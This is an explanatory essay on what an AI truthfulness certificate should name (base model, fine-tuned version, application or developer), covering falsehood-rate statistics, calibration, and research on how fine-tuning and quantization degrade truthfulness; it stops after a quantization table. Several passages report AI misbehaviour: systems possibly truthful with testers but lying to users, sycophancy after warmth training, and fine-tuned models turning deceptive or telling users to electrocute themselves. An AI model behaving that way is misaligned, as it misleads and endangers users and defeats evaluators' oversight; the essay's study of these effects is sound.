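# What an AI truthfulness certificate should cover: model, fine-tuned version, application or developer

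## What does a truthfulness certificate certify?

A truthfulness certificate is a third party's dated statement that an identified AI system keeps its false statements below a stated limit. The system may be a language model, which is a program that learns from very large collections of text and replies in ordinary prose, or a product built on one, such as a chat assistant or customer-service agent. The case for independent checking is that a language model's wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones, and few users can check them. In many trades, a laboratory similarly tests a product against a requirement and a certifier vouches for the result.

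The unit of certification is the object that a certificate names, and the certificate's claim applies only to that object. The object is obvious when a laboratory tests a kettle, but an AI certificate could cover a model, a version of that model that another company has trained further, a finished product with its own instructions and documents, or even the way a developer works.

### Truthfulness and honesty

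Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separated two properties that everyday speech runs together. A truthful system avoids stating falsehoods, whatever it internally "believes". An honest system states only what it believes. For any statement S:

- truthful: if the system states S, then S is true;
- honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.

They preferred truthfulness as a standard, largely because outsiders can check it. To test truthfulness, an evaluator compares a statement with the world. To test honesty, the evaluator must first establish what the system believes, and they were unsure what beliefs, if any, the systems of 2021 had. An honesty rule also has a loophole, because if training rewards both honesty and some convenient falsehood, a system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. A product that combines several models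 can also output a falsehood without any single part contradicting its own beliefs, just as a company spokesperson may sincerely repeat something that her colleagues know to be untrue. An evaluator of truthfulness can judge the whole product's output without finding the part responsible.

Since no system avoids every error, they proposed the narrower standard that a system should avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. Evaluators would investigate the question to judge whether a statement is likely to be false, and compare the system with other AI systems to judge whether it was negligent. They would not excuse a system for its own weakness, since that would reward companies for deploying systems that look weak. The comparison group improves with time, so the standard rises by default.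 A system that passed one year could fail the next without changing, which is reason enough to date a certificate.

### What a certificate has to name

*A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2026) bases certification on a property, a target and a plan for collecting evidence. A certification authority prepares the plan, an accredited laboratory carries it out, and the authority issues a certificate if the evidence supports the property for that target. The certificate includes the plan, so a reader can see what the laboratory did. If a model's maker keeps its training secret, the laboratory leaves training out of the assessment or relies on the available documentation. Two certificates for the same property may therefore be based on inspections of quite different depth.

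*Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) gives a more detailed template, based on the calibration certificates of measuring instruments. The certificate identifies the model, the version of its underlying software, the dataset and the test sample. It also records the score, its confidence interval and the method used to obtain both, along with a signature and a deadline for measuring again. In the worked example, a simulated pipeline that checks an AI agent's actions twice, the score is 0.808, the 95% interval runs from 0.768 to 0.847, and the certificate expires after ninety days. The pipeline passes a threshold of 0.75 because the whole interval lies above it, but the verdict for a threshold of 0.80 is "undecided" because 0.80 falls inside the interval. The score combines accuracy, robustness and explainability in predictive models and does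 not measure truthfulness, but a truthfulness certificate could use the same fields with little change.

A truthfulness certificate needs to state what it certifies, the requirement (the limit on false statements and what counts as one), the test conditions, the date and how long it is valid. It should also list the events, measured changes or dates that trigger recertification, after which it no longer holds without new evidence.

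### The 2021 proposal

In Evans and colleagues' proposal, a certification body tests a system before deployment and certifies it only if it meets a truthfulness standard. After deployment, an adjudication body reviews reported statements and rules on either the individual statement or the whole system. The certifier needs comprehensive access to the system and some guarantee that the developer will deploy the same one. The adjudicator needs records of the system's statements and their context, and the capacity to judge a great many statements.

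For a whole system, they suggested measuring the average rate of negligent falsehoods over some distribution of inputs. They foresaw two difficulties. If the system errs on one input in a thousand, the test needs at least thousands of inputs, and for a conversational system each input may require a live partner. The test inputs must also resemble real use, because a system might be truthful with automated testers but lie to people. Adjudication makes up for some of this because it examines real conversations, and they proposed searching a system's first few hundred conversations after release, with the users' consent. *Proof of claims and trustworthiness*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, quotes a comment to the agency in which the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, made a similar objection to relying on pre-deployment audits alone.

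They also considered the worst case. No current technique can rule out that some unusual input will produce a falsehood, so they looked for a weaker property that might hold for every input, such as never lying to conceal an earlier mistake. An evaluator could test for this with automatic follow-up questions.

Evans and colleagues write of certifying "AI systems", but they use the term for different things. Their definition of a linguistic AI system gives GPT-3, a model, as its example, while elsewhere they name Siri and Alexa, which are products. Under one arrangement, a developer obtains the certificate and the principal, the person or organisation operating the system, may display it to users. That arrangement is safe only if nothing the operator does affects truthfulness. Evans and colleagues did not believe this, since they list operators' instructions among the causes of falsehoods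 and note that fine-tuning or well-chosen prompts can turn GPT-3 towards promoting a particular goal. Their text best fits a certificate that covers the system as deployed, because they require the deployed system to match the certified one.

Their chapters on evaluation and governance don't define the boundary of that system. They give no rule for whether a new set of instructions makes a new system, or for how long a certificate remains valid after an update. The check they propose for users is also imprecise about which system is certified. A user would verify that a known company deployed the system, that the company claims certification for it, that a recognised body has certified one of the company's AIs, and that no one has ever revoked any of the company's certificates. Most of this concerns the company's record, so a company with one certified system and one uncertified system could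 pass all four checks for both if it falsely claimed certification for the second and nobody had yet caught it.

### Schemes in use in late 2026

As of October 2026, no known certificate caps an AI system's rate of false statements. The closest scheme is AIUC-1, which covers AI agents (systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions). The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a venture-backed startup, launched it in 2025. The security executive Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, counts more than fifty controls, with an annual audit and quarterly technical retests. BSI, the British standards body, audits the operational controls. One mandatory control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, requires vendors to have outside experts evaluate hallucinated (invented) outputs at least every three months. The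 control description specifies who does the testing and how often, but sets no maximum hallucination rate.

AIUC-1 also leaves open what is being certified. It does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit, and with which tools and data flows. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which model versions the audit covered, because a certificate for "the agent" usually will not cover what the buyer runs. He is also uneasy that one company writes the framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that those certificates make possible.

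Other schemes certify applications, people, management systems or single pieces of text. According to *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025), CertX certifies AI applications, while IEEE's CertifAIEd and a programme of the German testing company TÜV SÜD certify individual people. The ISO 42001 standard covers a company's management system, which a later section discusses. A vendor called Truth Vouch offers seals that score single pieces of text from 0 to 100. Tests that come without a certificate tend to examine the finished product. BSI offers to test a language model as an organisation has implemented it, and the glossary for the ARIA test programme of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines field testing as people using applications in realistic settings. Legal-technology vendors also make claims about hallucinations in their own products, but even an accurate claim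 of this kind is not a certificate. The researcher Damien Charlotin tracks these claims, as Pacifici (2026) notes in *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*.

### The parts that produce an answer

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a medicines assistant on its website, and a customer asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. The chain pays a provider for access to a language model that runs on the provider's computers, and it has added instructions and a store of documents.

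The reply begins with a base model, which has learned only to predict text and has picked up human misconceptions in the process. Evans and colleagues cite GPT-3's answers that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck and that people typically use 10% of their brains. In instruction training, the provider trains the model further, often on human ratings, until it follows requests. If the raters reward pleasing falsehoods, the model learns to produce more of them. The provider releases the result as a general-purpose model on which others build. Some customers fine-tune it by training its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) further on their own material, which produces a fine-tuned derivative. The pharmacy chain has not done this, though it has considered using its pharmacists' past replies.

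The chain's own contribution starts with the system prompt, which the model receives before the customer's message and which tells it to answer from the chain's documents and send doubtful cases to a pharmacist. Retrieval software then selects passages from those documents, mostly patient leaflets, and adds them to the model's input. With retrieval, much of the problem of truthfulness becomes one of choosing sources, as Evans and colleagues observed, and a model that accurately repeats an outdated leaflet states a falsehood. They would hold the operator responsible for misleading material that it supplied itself. The assistant can also call a tool to look up stock, and filters block certain questions and replies.

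The serving software that runs the model sits underneath all of this. Its settings determine how randomly the model chooses words and how precisely the computer stores the weights. Bena and colleagues tested several models compressed to roughly four or five bits per weight, and included that detail in the model names they reported. Few customers of a hosted service could report it.

The application is what the customer interacts with, and it consists of the model, system prompt, retrieval, tools, filters and interface. The configuration is wider and includes every part and setting that produces an answer at a given moment, including the serving software. The chain controls perhaps half of the configuration. It can ask the provider for a snapshot, which is a model version meant to stay fixed, or for an alias, which is a name that the provider may point to newer versions. In either case, the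 provider may change something without announcing it (a silent update).

### The falsehood rate

Let s be a configuration and D a distribution of questions, that is, a list of the kinds of question that people ask together with how often each kind comes up. The falsehood rate is

F(s, D) = the probability that s gives a false answer to a question drawn at random from D.

A certificate with limit ε certifies that F(s, D) ≤ ε for the s and the D that the laboratory tested. This doesn't logically imply anything about another configuration or another set of questions, so any wider claim needs further evidence.

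Both the model and the input matter in practice. Bena and colleagues measured order bias, a different property from truthfulness, in an application that picks the most relevant security checks from a list. They gave it each list in two random orders and recorded the share of its picks that changed. With Google's Gemma 3 as the model, the average share was 0.298 for lists of up to 25 checks and 0.637 for longer ones. When they replaced Gemma with a DeepSeek model, the average over all lists rose from 0.524 to 0.761.

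A change in D alone can determine whether the pharmacy's assistant meets a limit on F. Suppose 90% of questions concern opening hours and stock, with 0.5% of answers false, and 10% concern doses and interactions, with 8% false. Then F = 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.25%, which meets a limit of 2%. If the share of medical questions rises to 30% in a bad winter, F becomes 0.7 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 8% = 2.75%, which exceeds the limit even though the assistant hasn't changed.

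Statisticians attach the same condition to formal guarantees. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), on models that answer questions about medical images, limits its certified error bound to cases where the test questions and the questions in use are exchangeable, meaning that either set could have been the other. The certificate in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) applies to a deployed system at a stated operating point, and requires the system to abstain or hand the case over when the certificate's validity condition fails. The pharmacy's certificate could include a similar field, listing the kinds of questions the laboratory never asked.

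F can also only be estimated. If a laboratory asks the assistant n independent questions and finds no false answers, it can claim with 95% confidence that F is below about 3/n. Supporting a limit of 1% therefore takes about 300 answers with no falsehoods, and a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000. F also doesn't measure usefulness or harm. A system that declines every question has a falsehood rate of zero, and a wrong closing time counts as much as a wrong drug dose. A certifier would want to report the share of questions answered alongside F, and probably a separate limit for serious errors.

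### Four candidate units

In these terms, choosing a unit of certification means choosing how much of s the certificate pins down.

| Unit | What the certificate would name in the pharmacy's case | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | The provider's model, in one version | The chain's system prompt, documents, tools and filters |
| Fine-tuned derivative | The version that the chain might train on its pharmacists' replies | The same additions around the model |
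| Application | The assistant as customers meet it | The provider's serving software, unless the certifier records it too |
| Developer's way of working | The procedures by which the provider or the chain builds, tests and releases systems | The falsehood rate of any particular system |

A laboratory must run a model or a fine-tuned derivative in some configuration to measure its F, even if that configuration is just a blank system prompt and default settings. The result applies to that configuration, which may be one that no customer uses. A developer's way of working is not a value of s, so a certificate for it would contain no F.

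## Can one certificate for a general-purpose model cover everything built on it?

If a laboratory certified a provider's model once, the pharmacy chain and every other customer might not, in principle, need to run their own tests. The laboratory would first have to decide which model to name on the certificate, because the provider has at least a base model and the general-purpose model it released.

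### The base model and the released model

A base model continues text and can repeat misconceptions as it does so, as GPT-3's answer about the broken mirror showed. Evans and colleagues list imitating web text among the techniques that may lead to untruthful AI.

Cleaner text would not solve the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that base models will make certain kinds of error even if their training text contains none. Their argument turns the model into a classifier. Take a mixture of statements, half valid and half false, and call a statement valid whenever the model gives it more than a threshold probability. Then, roughly,

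rate of false output ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − (number of valid responses ÷ number of false ones) − δ,

where δ measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so no classifier can sort unseen ones well, and each person has 364 wrong dates, which makes the middle term small. δ is usually small too. If it were large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its fit to the training text, and training tends to find such easy gains. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

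A released model can avoid this result by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does calculations, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They argue that released models still guess because developers optimise them for tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance.

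A model's score on a truthfulness test can change a lot between the base model and the released version, as GPT-4's did. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It improved greatly after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings to train the model. On school and professional exams, the base and RLHF versions did equally well on average. OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions, so some of the improvement may come from training on the test questions.

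### Calibration before and after instruction training

Instruction training also affects calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions on which it is 70% confident. Calibration isn't the same as truthfulness, because a calibrated model that is only 30% confident in its answers will get most of them wrong. Calibration matters to a certifier because a system can hold back doubtful answers only if something in it tracks which ones are doubtful. But *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points out that calibration is a property of the model's internal probabilities, which aren't automatically conveyed to the user.

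OpenAI found that the GPT-4 base model was highly calibrated on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and that later training significantly reduced its calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) repeated the comparison on six newer models whose developers published the versions from before and after this training. Calibration error here is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 0 (no gap) to 1.

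| Model | Accuracy, base → released | Calibration error, base → released |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.07 → 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.06 → 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.04 → 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.04 → 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 0.06 → 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.10 → 0.25 |

All six models became more accurate but worse calibrated. The training itself added 13.1 percentage points to the average calibration error, and the chat format, which marks the turns of user and assistant, added another 2.7. The models were also more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own than when it attributed the same answer to the user. The average difference was 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence.

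In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues extended the comparison to open questions. For each question, they sampled fifty answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 tests, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, while many instruction-trained models were overconfident. Step-by-step reasoning worsened calibration on mathematics even in base models.

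Researchers disagree about which kind of training harms calibration. In one family of models, Nakkiran and colleagues found that the version trained only on example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but the version further trained on preferences between answers did not. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that training on examples also causes overconfidence, regardless of the dataset, though changing the training targets reduced it with little loss of accuracy. In models that also handle images, *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) found that fine-tuning improved calibration more often than it worsened it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the problem to developers' habit of optimising for accuracy without measuring calibration.

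A certifier therefore can't apply a base model's result, good or bad, to the released model. The laboratory has to test the released model in its chat format. It should preferably use several wordings, since *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found the chat version of Llama 2 more sensitive to paraphrase than the base version.

### The case for certifying the released model

The obvious argument for a single certificate is that it would cost less. If a thousand companies built applications on one model and each ran the 3,000-question test that a limit of 0.1% requires, somebody would have to judge three million answers, compared with 3,000 for a single test of the model. Many small companies would never pay for their share.

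A single certificate for a general-purpose model can replace separate tests only for customers whose questions resemble those in the original test. If 0.1% of a 3,000-question test concerns drug interactions, the laboratory has asked three questions on that subject. Even if the model answers all three correctly, its falsehood rate on drug interactions could be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence.

Applications also differ in how much error they can tolerate. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model, in each test question, to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), and "I don't know" scores zero. With confidence p, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal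 penalty would depend on the application and its users. A model-level certificate could partly address this by reporting results at several thresholds, so that the pharmacy chain could use the results at a strict threshold and a quiz app those at a lenient one.

A better argument for certifying the model is that only the developer of a hosted model controls its weights. The pharmacy chain can't inspect or repair them, and a laboratory needs the developer's cooperation to examine anything beyond the model's replies. Proposals to license the most capable models before release also hold the developer responsible. NTIA reports that some commenters, including OpenAI, strongly supported licensing, but usually because of catastrophic risk rather than false statements. Opponents told the agency that mandatory licences would protect large incumbents and might delay corrections to products already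 in use. A voluntary certificate largely avoids both objections, but the developer still doesn't control the answers. The chain writes the system prompt and chooses the leaflets, and the developer has never seen either.

Some faults in a model can reach everything built on it. If a model has learned a wrong dose for a rare drug, any application that relies on the model's memory can repeat it. A thousand application tests, each with a few questions on rare drugs, could all miss the error, while a large central test has a better chance of finding it. A pass for the model is still weak evidence about the finished product, because an application can add faults of its own. A failure is more informative because it gives a customer reason to look for the same fault in its own application, although an application can avoid the error by supplying the right leaflet. *TruthfulQA* (2021), the paper that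 introduced the misconceptions test, likewise says that a strong score does not imply truthfulness in a specialised domain, but a poor one indicates a lack of robustness.

### What developers publish in 2026

Developers already publish model-level results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online digest of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that on a multilingual test of facts the model answered incorrectly 12.1% of the time and said it was unsure 55.2% of the time. On questions with a false premise, it rejected the premise in 80.0% of cases, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had made the false-premise test harder, so those figures can't be compared with the ones in its earlier cards.

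Other claims cannot be converted into a limit. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant makes 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, measured on OpenAI's own test set. That could describe a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how test conditions can differ for one model, although the results concern safety rather than truthfulness. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests without system-level safeguards, but tested behaviour towards users under 18 with the relevant protections switched on. It chose difficult cases and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Nineteen days after publication, it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, because it had misconfigured the evaluation.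 Anyone relying on such a score as a certificate would have needed to know about the correction.

Independent testers supply figures that are easier to compare. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall launched in October 2026, puts Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate at 4%, the lowest of any model. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined, so it differs from the falsehood rate F. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 50% gives false answers to half of the remaining 40%, so its F on that test is 20%. A model may also get a low hallucination rate by often declining to answer. In August 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the previous version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. It is a very small model that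 presumably declined most of what it didn't know.

General ability is a poor guide to these results. karozieminski's *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?* notes that GPT-5.5 led several coding and reasoning benchmarks in spring 2026, while its hallucination rate on the older test was 86%, against 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Even the entries for single models describe configurations. The August entry for Claude Fable 5 specifies maximum effort and names a second model, Opus 4.8, as a fallback. A certificate for "Claude Fable 5" would have to repeat those details or leave readers to guess them.

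### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes evaluation results, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. None of these duties sets a maximum rate of false statements.

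The Act requires a general-purpose model's provider to supply information, but its accuracy requirement applies to high-risk systems, whose providers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions for use. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (Ferrario, 2026) describes the procedure as a conformity assessment before the system goes on the market, monitoring afterwards, and a new assessment after a substantial modification.

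Ferrario argues that the Act has no test for deciding when two systems in use at the same time count as the same, and so when evidence about one holds for the other. He proposes that they must have the same intended function and the same requirements for working properly, and meet those requirements to the same degree. In his example, two border-control systems are built on the same open-source models but differ in speed and interface. Whether they count as the same depends on whether speed is one of the requirements. On this view, sharing a model isn't enough to make two systems the same, so evidence about a travel agent's chatbot would not apply to the pharmacy's assistant merely because both companies use the same provider.

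### What a customer may infer

Suppose a certificate puts the model's falsehood rate at 1%, and 5% of the test questions were about medicines. If all the false answers were to those questions, the rate on medicines would be 1% ÷ 5% = 20%, so the overall rate rules out only a medicines rate above 20%. A certificate that gave a separate rate for each subject would be far more useful, because the chain could weight the rates by its own mix of questions. The chain would still be assuming that the laboratory's questions about medicines resemble the ones its customers ask.

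Even the weighted figure holds only for the configuration the laboratory tested. The chain can reasonably use a model-level certificate to choose between models and to decide which subjects to test hardest in its own assistant, but it can't display the certificate as a claim about the assistant.

### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, a certificate can name an exact file. Other laboratories can repeat the test on that file, and no provider can alter a copy that a customer already holds. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues could separate the effect of training from the effect of the chat format only because they had both versions of each model and could run them as they liked.

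The same freedom weakens the argument based on the developer's control. Anyone can train an open model further, compress it or run it with different software, often under a similar name, and the developer can't recall the copies if the model later fails a test. The AI Act also exempts providers of free and open-source models from the duties to keep technical documentation and inform companies that build on the model, unless it carries systemic risk. A customer may then have the certified file but little information about how the developer made or tested it. A certificate for an open model should therefore identify the unmodified weights, their numerical precision and the chat format, and anyone who changes any of these should have to produce new evidence.

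## Does a certificate survive fine-tuning?

Several experiments have found that fine-tuning often has unexpected effects. The pharmacy chain might train an open model on a few thousand of its pharmacists' past replies and expect it to sound more like them while knowing as much about medicines as before, but the chain could be wrong. This unpredictability is a reason to require new evidence even after small changes to a model's weights.

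### What fine-tuning does to the weights

In fine-tuning, software shows the model an example, compares the model's output with the desired reply, and adjusts the weights to make that reply more probable. Full fine-tuning can adjust every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper method, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a table of weights W, the new table is

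W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A,

where B and A are two narrow tables, r (the rank) is their width, and α is a scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 holds 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

An operator can store the adapter as a separate file and add it when the model runs. The operator could then truthfully claim to use the certified weights file, even though the adapter changes the answers. A certificate for a model therefore has to count any adapter as part of the weights.

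Neither method confines its effects to the subject of the training examples, because many of the weights that help produce an answer about ibuprofen also help produce one about Milan. The training procedure doesn't check answers to questions outside the training set unless someone adds that check. Training also teaches habits, such as how long to make an answer or how readily to agree.

### Training a model to be warm

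Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested a change meant to affect only style. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer tone while keeping its meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations. Four were open models with roughly 8 to 70 billion parameters, trained with rank-8 LoRA adapters. The fifth was GPT-4o, trained with full fine-tuning through OpenAI's service.

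All five warm models were less accurate than the originals. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on questions about conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points, which would take a model with an error rate of 5% to about 12.4%, past a limit of 10%. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points is higher than the 7.43-point average for plain questions.

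Fine-tuning itself does not explain the loss. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and the changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, included this control for only two models; the journal version added GPT-4o. Shorter replies explain little of the effect, since error rates were still 6.99 points higher after adjusting for length. The warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth, and commercial developers may train their models more carefully.

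The same warm models would have passed a common check for damage, because they did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and on a set of mathematics problems. The exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. *InstructReplay* (2026) found that MMLU also failed to show most of the damage to three models trained on question-and-answer pairs from two specialised domains. Their scores on four tests that require written answers fell by 35 points on average, while their MMLU scores stayed within three points of the originals. The written tests measure general ability, not truthfulness, and much of the loss came from answers in the wrong format. The answers in the training data averaged about 30 tokens (words or parts of words), while the original models' replies to general instructions averaged about 340.

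Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training also makes models easier to manipulate into harmful output. They ask whether the harm comes from warmth itself or from the way researchers build the training conversations. Their result concerns safety, but the same question matters for truthfulness. If the training conversations cause the errors, a developer could train a warm model that doesn't make them, and a certifier could not assume that a model makes these errors because it is warm.

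### Teaching a model new facts

The chain might also want to train the model on products released after its original training. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled study of this kind of training in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, each question many times with different examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

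The model learned facts it didn't know slowly, and they did little harm if training stopped early but a great deal if it continued. A version trained only on unknown facts scored 95.6% on other facts the model had reliably known after a short run, and 55.8% after a long one. A version trained only on facts the model already knew well stayed above 98% in both cases. The damage also extended to types of question absent from the training set, though it was smaller there.

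Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in newer open models. They trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested the model on other facts it had known beforehand. In their main model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on the test peaked at 93% and then fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy ended at 95.8%. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists other controlled studies that found the same problem in long-form writing and in ordinary instruction data.

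There are competing explanations for why fine-tuning on new facts can make a model less accurate about things it already knew. Training on unknown facts may teach the model to answer whether or not it knows, or the new facts may use up limited storage. Kaplan and colleagues argue for a third explanation, interference between similar items. When they trained a model on invented facts about places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When they attached the facts to random codes instead, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. Neither of the other explanations predicts this difference. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes related work in which newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

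If interference is the main cause, the number of new facts is a poor measure of the risk. Medicine names often share an ending, as lisinopril and ramipril do. A short list of new products could plausibly make a model less accurate about old ones, though Kaplan and colleagues didn't test medicines.

### Bad examples and dishonesty

A training set may also contain wrong or harmful examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and even told users to electrocute themselves. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour emergent misalignment. The original finding concerns harmful behaviour in general, but later studies measured dishonesty and false answers.

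In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on correct and incorrect versions of code, mathematics and medical advice. They measured honesty by comparing what the model stated under pressure with what it stated when asked neutrally. On one set of factual questions, the honesty score was 34.3 after training on incorrect mathematics and 56.9 after training on correct mathematics. For medical advice, the scores were 38.0 and 55.1.

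They also mixed bad medical advice into ordinary instruction data. When it made up 1% of the data, Qwen 2.5 7B's honesty score fell by 25% relative to the original model, and Llama's fell by 8%. Results on a second test of deception were much less regular. Llama's deception rate was 25.7% with clean data, 21.1% with 5% bad data, 30.6% with 30%, and 26.7% with 50%. This is noisy evidence that a little bad data can make a model less honest. It bears on truthfulness to the extent that the model's beliefs are correct, because a model that contradicts a correct belief says something false.

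Domingues and colleagues measured false answers directly. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets already known to cause misalignment, and scored eight behaviours separately. For each behaviour, they calculated

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before),

so 0 means no change and 1 means that the model now always shows the behaviour. A shift of 0.4 would raise a hallucination rate of 20% to 52%. The average shift in hallucination was 0.73 for Ministral 3 14B, 0.41 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.32 for Qwen3 8B, but only 0.001 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.003 for Qwen3.8 27B. Twelve of the datasets had a harmless counterpart with the same prompts and good replies, and training on those caused almost no misalignment.

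Ministral's result may partly reflect lost ability, because its scores on general tests fell by 6.7 points. Qwen3.8 may have resisted only because its unusual design left much of the model beyond the adapter's reach. Each combination was trained only once. Even so, a certifier could not justify applying one model's result to another.

A certifier could not rely on a general misalignment score either. Models trained on one set of wrong mathematics scored zero for misalignment on the eight-question test that most studies use, although their deception had shifted by 0.31 on average. Similarly, Gemma 4's hallucination rate barely moved, but its deception shifted by 0.43.

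### Storing the weights at lower precision

Quantization changes a model's weights without training it on new examples. Developers typically store each weight in 16 bits. Rounding the weights to 8, 4 or 2 bits lets the model run on cheaper hardware, but each weight can then take far fewer values. A 4-bit weight can take only 16.

In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge statements true or false before and after quantization. AWQ, GPTQ and AQLM are quantization methods that choose the rounded values differently. The figures below are the percentages of correct judgements on simple statements and on pairs of statements joined by "and".

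| Model | Precision and method | Simple statements | Joined statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16-bit original | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| | 4-bit, AWQ | 95.1% | 90.4% |
| | 4-bit, GPTQ | 96.8% | 94.9% |
| | 2-bit, AQLM (first setting) | 85.1% | 91.3% |
| | 2-bit, AQLM (second setting) | 68.5% | 81.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 16-bit original | 96.3% | 91.8% |
| | 4-bit, AWQ | 94.1% | 73.7% |
| | 4-bit, GPTQ | 95.9% | 93.4% |
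| Llama 3.1 70B | 16-bit original | 98.0% | 96.7% |
| | 4-bit, AWQ | 97.6% | 95.6% |
| | 2-bit, AQLM | 97.2% | 93.4% |

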